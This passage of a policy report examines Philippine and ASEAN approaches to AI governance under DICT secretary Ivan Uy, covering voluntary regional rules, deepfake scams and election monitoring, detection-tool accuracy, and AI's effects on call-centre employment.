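Martin Romualdez, then Speaker of the Philippine House, wanted ASEAN to go further and adopt a legal framework for AI. In January 2024, two weeks before the ministers endorsed the guide, he said the Philippines would propose one when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. He wanted to base it on Philippine legislation that Congress still has not passed. Uy does not appear to have taken a public position on the plan.

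The main argument for voluntary rules is that ASEAN's members differ so much. Fong, an economist at a Singapore research institute, noted that their capacity to regulate varies widely. When she compared them in 2024, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy, while the Philippines mentioned the subject only in broader plans. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific policies, and Thailand was trying to introduce mandatory standards. A single law for all members could be too demanding for the weakest regulators or too lax for the strongest. Voluntary rules also give businesses more room to try new uses of AI, which fits Uy's warning about over-legislation, although he was talking about national law.

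However, as Fong acknowledged, the same flexibility could make the guide ineffective. Careless banks are less likely to follow it than careful ones, so the customers who most need protection are the least likely to get it. Protection also varies between countries, since Vietnam has a binding AI law and the Philippines does not.

Fong's other concern was cost. Small firms spend less than large ones on compliance in total but more per employee, and many lack staff with the right skills. Both problems could discourage them from following the guide, but they are even stronger objections to a binding law, unless it has lighter requirements for small firms.

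Fong also cited ASEAN's lack of a central legislature as a reason for a light approach, but its governments can make binding treaties. In Manila on 14 November 2026, all 11 members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is legally binding and covers e-commerce, digital payments, data flows, cybersecurity and digital trade (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). They had been negotiating it since 2023. An AI treaty would probably be harder to agree on, because this agreement offers businesses easier access to other members' markets, while AI rules mostly impose costs.

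### ASEAN's work on AI in 2026

Marcos said the digital pact would guide the region on AI (CNA, *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy*, 2026), although it is mainly a trade agreement. *Philippine President Marcos looks to Singapore to build on ASEAN digital pact* (Cepeda, 2026) reported that Marcos wanted Singapore to help put the pact into action in 2027.

Malaysia proposed the most important new body for AI safety, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN leaders agreed to create it in October 2025, when Malaysia chaired the bloc. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) describes the network as voluntary. The digital ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration in January 2026, and the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be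 based in KL* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026* lists training, research and sharing good practices among the network's planned work, under a council of senior officials. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish the network formally by the end of the year, according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026).

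The Philippines' own proposals were mostly about helping small businesses use AI. At the Cebu summit in May, leaders welcomed its plan for an "AI MSME Hub" for micro, small and medium enterprises, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). They also called for human oversight and accountability in the use of AI, according to Business Today's *ASEAN Adopts Key Maritime, Climate, Disaster Cooperation Agreements At Cebu Summit* (2026). By July ASEAN was also drafting a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small firms. There is no sign that the Philippines presented the legal framework promised by Romualdez, who had lost the speakership in September 2025.

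In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told ASEAN leaders in Manila that developing countries needed a stronger voice in making rules for new technologies (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*). Banks may get more detailed common rules before other businesses do. The region's banking associations, also meeting in Manila that month, agreed to work towards a common baseline for AI governance (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*). A baseline from industry associations could give banks more precise guidance on checking their lending software, but a rejected loan applicant could not enforce it unless a regulator or legislature made it binding.

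## Uy on deepfakes, scams and lost jobs

Uy described deception more concretely than any other AI danger. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video in which a person seems to say or do something they did not. In April 2024, a fake recording circulated in which President Marcos appeared to direct the military to act against another country. Uy expected more fakes as elections approached and asked for money for tools and training. "If this is a war, we need weapons," he said, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT chief anticipates rise in ‘deepfake’ incidents as election nears* (2024).

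Uy gave his fullest account in a palace interview on 5 August 2024, which the Presidential Communications Office transcribed as *Malacañang Insider*. Many of his examples were scams. Criminals put celebrities' faces and voices into advertisements for products the celebrities had never endorsed. A mother might get a message in her child's voice that uses the child's pet name for her and asks for money because of a stolen phone or an accident. Uy advised calling the child. He thought political fakes were most destructive when they came out a few days before a vote, because the victim would have no time to deny them.

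### The laws and money he asked for

Uy told his interviewer that an adult depicted in a deepfake could probably rely only on defamation law. He wanted Congress to pass one broad law against online harm, covering phishing, scams, deepfakes and misinformation, rather than a law on deepfakes alone. Courts read criminal laws narrowly, in favour of the accused, so a law that names one technique may be useless once criminals switch to another.

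This is a good reason not to write the name of a technology into a criminal law. But courts read criminal laws narrowly so that people are not punished for conduct the law did not clearly forbid, and a crime of "causing harm online" would remove much of that protection. It could cover a true report about a corrupt mayor, since the report harms the mayor. The proposal also fits poorly with Uy's warning, five months later, about over-legislation, since a narrow measure such as House Bill 10567, on undisclosed deepfakes, was the kind he had argued against.

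He also wanted penalties for social media platforms, which he called "enablers". He compared them to banks, which can face penalties under money-laundering rules even when they are not the criminals. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can check a customer's identity against documents, while a platform would have to decide whether a clip is a lie, a joke or an opinion. If it faced fines only for leaving posts up, it would have good reason to delete anything doubtful.

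Uy's last request was for special funds exempt from ordinary procurement rules, which he thought were too slow for fighting cybercriminals. About seven people had resigned from his department's cybersecurity group because private companies paid them two or three times as much. With special funds, the department might have bought software faster, but the funds would not by themselves have raised anyone's salary, and money spent outside the usual rules is harder to audit.

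### Watermarks and government replies

In October 2024, at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, Uy said the government was working with AI providers such as OpenAI and Google. He wanted their tools to watermark what they produced, according to ABS-CBN's *Philippines working with AI providers to root out deepfakes* (2024). He described a visible warning. Providers can also hide a signal in the file for software to read.

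Watermarks would help when people use the big companies' products and leave the mark in place. A determined forger can download an open model and run it without a watermark, or crop out a visible one. If most AI videos carried a mark, viewers might trust an unmarked fake more. Some viewers do not care whether a video is AI-generated. In Fortune's (2025) coverage of AI videos that Philippine politicians were sharing about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte, one defence of a clip was that its point was right even if it was AI.

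Uy's other idea, which he called a "right to reply", came from Singapore. He said the government there can put its own version of the facts next to a disputed post, while the original stays up and readers judge for themselves.

Singapore's 2019 statute on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, but they can also order people to stop communicating a statement, and the government can have access to it blocked. Knowingly spreading certain falsehoods can lead to prison. The minister first decides what is false, and the person who posted it can go to court only afterwards. Singapore doesn't rely on replies for election deepfakes either. The day before Uy spoke, its digital minister opened the second reading of a bill on them (Teo, 2024, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). The resulting law bans realistic fakes of candidates during an election and lets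 officials order their removal. Singapore also had separate laws for falsehoods and online crimes, so it was a poor example of the single law Uy had recommended in August.

Philippine election lawyers had already raised free-speech objections. The Legal Network for Truthful Elections, a monitoring group, had studied other countries' disinformation policies and found that regulating content led to "censorship and abuse" (Galaura, 2024, *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*). It preferred to make campaigns disclose their use of AI. Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer at the University of the Philippines, thought rules for platforms were constitutionally safer than rules for campaigns because they would not regulate the campaigns' own speech. His argument works well for a rule such as requiring platforms to label all political advertisements, but less well for Uy's penalties,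 which would depend on what a post said.

Uy says the original post stays up, which partly answers the censorship objection, since a reader who sees both versions loses nothing. But a government reply can still intimidate the person who posted, especially in a country where online libel is a crime, and there is still the question of who should check the government when its own version is wrong. His department's election work also went beyond replying to posts.

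### Monitoring the election

On 29 January 2025, at the same forum where he warned against over-legislation, Uy said he had deployed people to search social media for disinformation and deepfakes. His department would then work with the Commission on Elections (Comelec) to take the content down or warn the public, according to the Inquirer's *DICT deploys teams to combat election-related misinformation* (2025). Uy said Comelec had "full jurisdiction" during the election period and that his department acted on its directions. Comelec's authority gave the work a clearer legal basis, but once a post is taken down, readers can't compare it with the government's version.

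The teams could search public pages, but they could not see much of what worried Uy. At the forum he complained that people shared false articles in groups on Viber, a messaging app, and assumed they were true. In August he had explained that the government would need court orders to look inside such private chats.

In September 2024 Alexander Ramos, head of the cybercrime centre attached to Uy's department, was still looking for a deepfake detector, although he assured reporters that the government already had sufficient technology, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *DICT searching for anti-deepfake technology*. A new detector became public on 12 March 2025, six days after Uy resigned. It cost 2 million pesos and could check a photo or video within 30 seconds with 95% accuracy, according to Rosales (2025), in *DICT Procures Digital Tool vs Poll Deep Fakes*.

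When fakes are rare, most of the clips that a 95% accurate tool flags may be real. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time on both real and fake clips, and someone runs it on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. It catches 95 of the fakes but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 real clips, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged clips, or about one in six, are fake.

The tool's flags are much more reliable if people scan only clips they already suspect. If 500 of 1,000 clips were fake, the tool would flag 475 fakes and 25 real clips, so 95% of its flags would be right. The government planned something like this. Ramos wanted election watchdogs, universities and fact-checkers to run the tool on suspicious material that people reported to them. Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* (2025) reported that the government had bought 500 licences from Ensign, a Singapore-based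 company, after comparing four products. Even then, the tool could flag a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe, and the candidate could use the result to deny it.

The palace announced a National Deepfake Task Force on 20 March, two weeks after Uy left. The Presidential Communications Office led it, with the DICT and the National Bureau of Investigation among its partners. Ramos promised that the tool would be used for independent fact-checking and that the government would not dictate the results. By then the cybercrime centre had received at least 200 reports of deepfake scams and misleading content.

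Uy wanted to add AI to the eGov app's reporting function, so that people who forwarded a suspicious message would be warned if it matched known scams. In March 2025 the function let users submit suspicious links for investigation, a slower process than the warning he had described. Under his successor Henry Aguda, the department sought help from telecommunications companies and planned a shared dashboard of illegal sites for quick removal, according to the Presidential Communications Office.

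### Deepfakes in the May 2025 vote

Deepfakes appeared in the campaign, as Uy had predicted, but simpler fakes were more common. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, counted 35 altered claims that a coalition of fact-checkers identified between 11 February and 10 May. Eleven probably involved deepfake technology. The other 24 used cruder methods, such as doctored images and misleading cuts of real footage. Watermarks on AI tools would not have stopped these, and a deepfake detector might not catch them either.

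One deepfake showed First Lady Liza Araneta-Marcos dancing in a campaign video for the senatorial candidates of former president Rodrigo Duterte, her husband's rival. Its makers used a photograph she had posted from Rome while attending Pope Francis's funeral, so it came out in roughly the last two weeks before the vote. That is close to the timing Uy feared, but fact-checkers identified it before election day, and nobody has shown that a late deepfake changed a result.

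The EU Election Observation Mission expected disinformation to dominate the campaign but concluded that it had a limited impact. It credited Comelec's tough stance and work with 24 organisations, as well as the platforms' efforts. Comelec sent Meta, the owner of Facebook, 1,326 requests to remove content, and Meta approved 94% of them within 24 hours. Meta could therefore remove a fake released three days before the vote from Facebook while two days remained, though copies might survive in private chats. The DICT played a smaller part, reporting to Meta several cases of coordinated messages.

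The reassuring verdict has limits. According to Chi (2025), in *Disinformation had 'limited impact' on polls*, platforms told the observers that coordinated fake accounts were getting harder to find, and one of the mission's analysts said the full picture was beyond its scope. A more critical report by the Sigla Research Center, covered in PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drove 2025 midterm election narratives, study finds* (2025), described manipulative social media narratives meant to undermine trust in the results. Both could be right, since misleading narratives can spread without forged videos. The evidence suggests that Uy was right about the threat of deepfakes, but that it was smaller than he feared, at least in 2025.

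### Whether AI or another worker takes the job

Uy's other main worry was employment. In March 2023 he said AI could keep the Philippine BPO industry first in the world or bring mass unemployment. He thought call-centre agents should move up to handling the cases that software cannot resolve. For example, a chatbot might reset passwords while an agent helped a customer whose account had been stolen.

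That June he was more optimistic. He said in the interview Panay News reprinted that AI would not replace a worker, but "another person who knows how to use AI" would. He admitted that some people would lose their jobs while others who had none would find them. In San Francisco that November he again proposed training to prepare workers, whereas House Bill 9448 would have restricted employers.

His claim about replacement may be right about who keeps a job, but it leaves out how many jobs there are. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, and AI lets each handle twice as many calls. Demand would have to double for the centre to keep them all. If demand grows by only half, the centre needs 75 agents. All 75 may be good at using AI, but training the other 25 would not have saved their jobs there.

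So far the gains seem to be smaller than that. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cited 2025 research in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the least experienced workers gaining most. With a 15% gain, 87 agents could do the work of 100, and demand would need to grow by only 15% to keep the other 13 employed.

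Demand might well grow that much. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An American company might send more calls to Manila if software helped agents with their English. But Uy's slogan covers only AI that helps agents, not AI that resolves calls without them.

### The jobs record in 2025 and 2026

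Philippine employment has kept growing. Contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. Ayeng (2026) reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that the number of workers comes from the industry's own association. Punongbayan warned that a rising total does not rule out displacement, because companies can cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more people without AI.

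Worldwide, by contrast, the number of call-centre workers in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight quarters of year-on-year decline, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The fall began in rich countries, so the Philippines could be gaining work that they are losing. That would protect Filipino workers only while there was work left to move or new demand to replace it.

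Revelio's findings are also discouraging for Uy's idea that agents can move up. In the middle-income countries it studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These workers did not necessarily have the training Uy wanted, but few moved up under existing conditions.

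IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing industry's association, had planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028 but now projects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million (IBPAP, 2026). The industry had about 1.9 million workers in 2025, so it might shrink. In *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, Zapanta attributes the cut partly to AI. Punongbayan saw it partly as a correction of an ambitious target, which would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. He also pointed to American proposals to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad.

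Revenue is growing faster than employment. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, gave 2026 growth forecasts of 5.3% for revenue and 3.6% for jobs, and attributed the gap largely to automation and to clients who pay for results instead of hours. Job totals may also miss some hardship, because Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", suspending their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees of the American company TTEC complained to the labour department after losing their jobs, which they blamed on a client ending its contract. Their case shows how insecure the work can be even in a growing industry, though it is not evidence of losses to AI.

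Older forecasts were much gloomier. In May 2023 Senator Imee Marcos cited a study by Oxford Economics and the technology company Cisco that predicted the Philippines would lose at least 1.1 million jobs by 2028 (Senate of the Philippines, *IMEE*, 2023). The study predated ChatGPT and covered the whole economy, so BPO figures cannot confirm or refute it. By late 2026 the BPO industry had not seen the mass unemployment Uy feared, but it had not grown as planned either.

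BPO employees in Davao told Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, that AI helped them reply faster and write better English, but they feared it would eventually replace them. In The Star's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* (2024), a workers' advocate said companies had trained agents in voice work and soft skills such as empathy, which left a large gap between them and people with the technical skills to work with AI. Uy's call for retraining addressed this gap.

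It is much harder to tell how much retraining his department delivered. IBPAP credits the DICT and the government's technical skills agency as partners in Project UNLAD, which offers free training to employees, but its 2026 outlook includes no figures on how many people were trained or found better work. Punongbayan thought the government should judge training by whether people got jobs, kept them and earned more. He also wanted employers to offer paid apprenticeships, because new agents traditionally learn on simple calls. If chatbots take those calls, beginners will need another way to learn to handle the exceptions that Uy wanted to leave to human agents.
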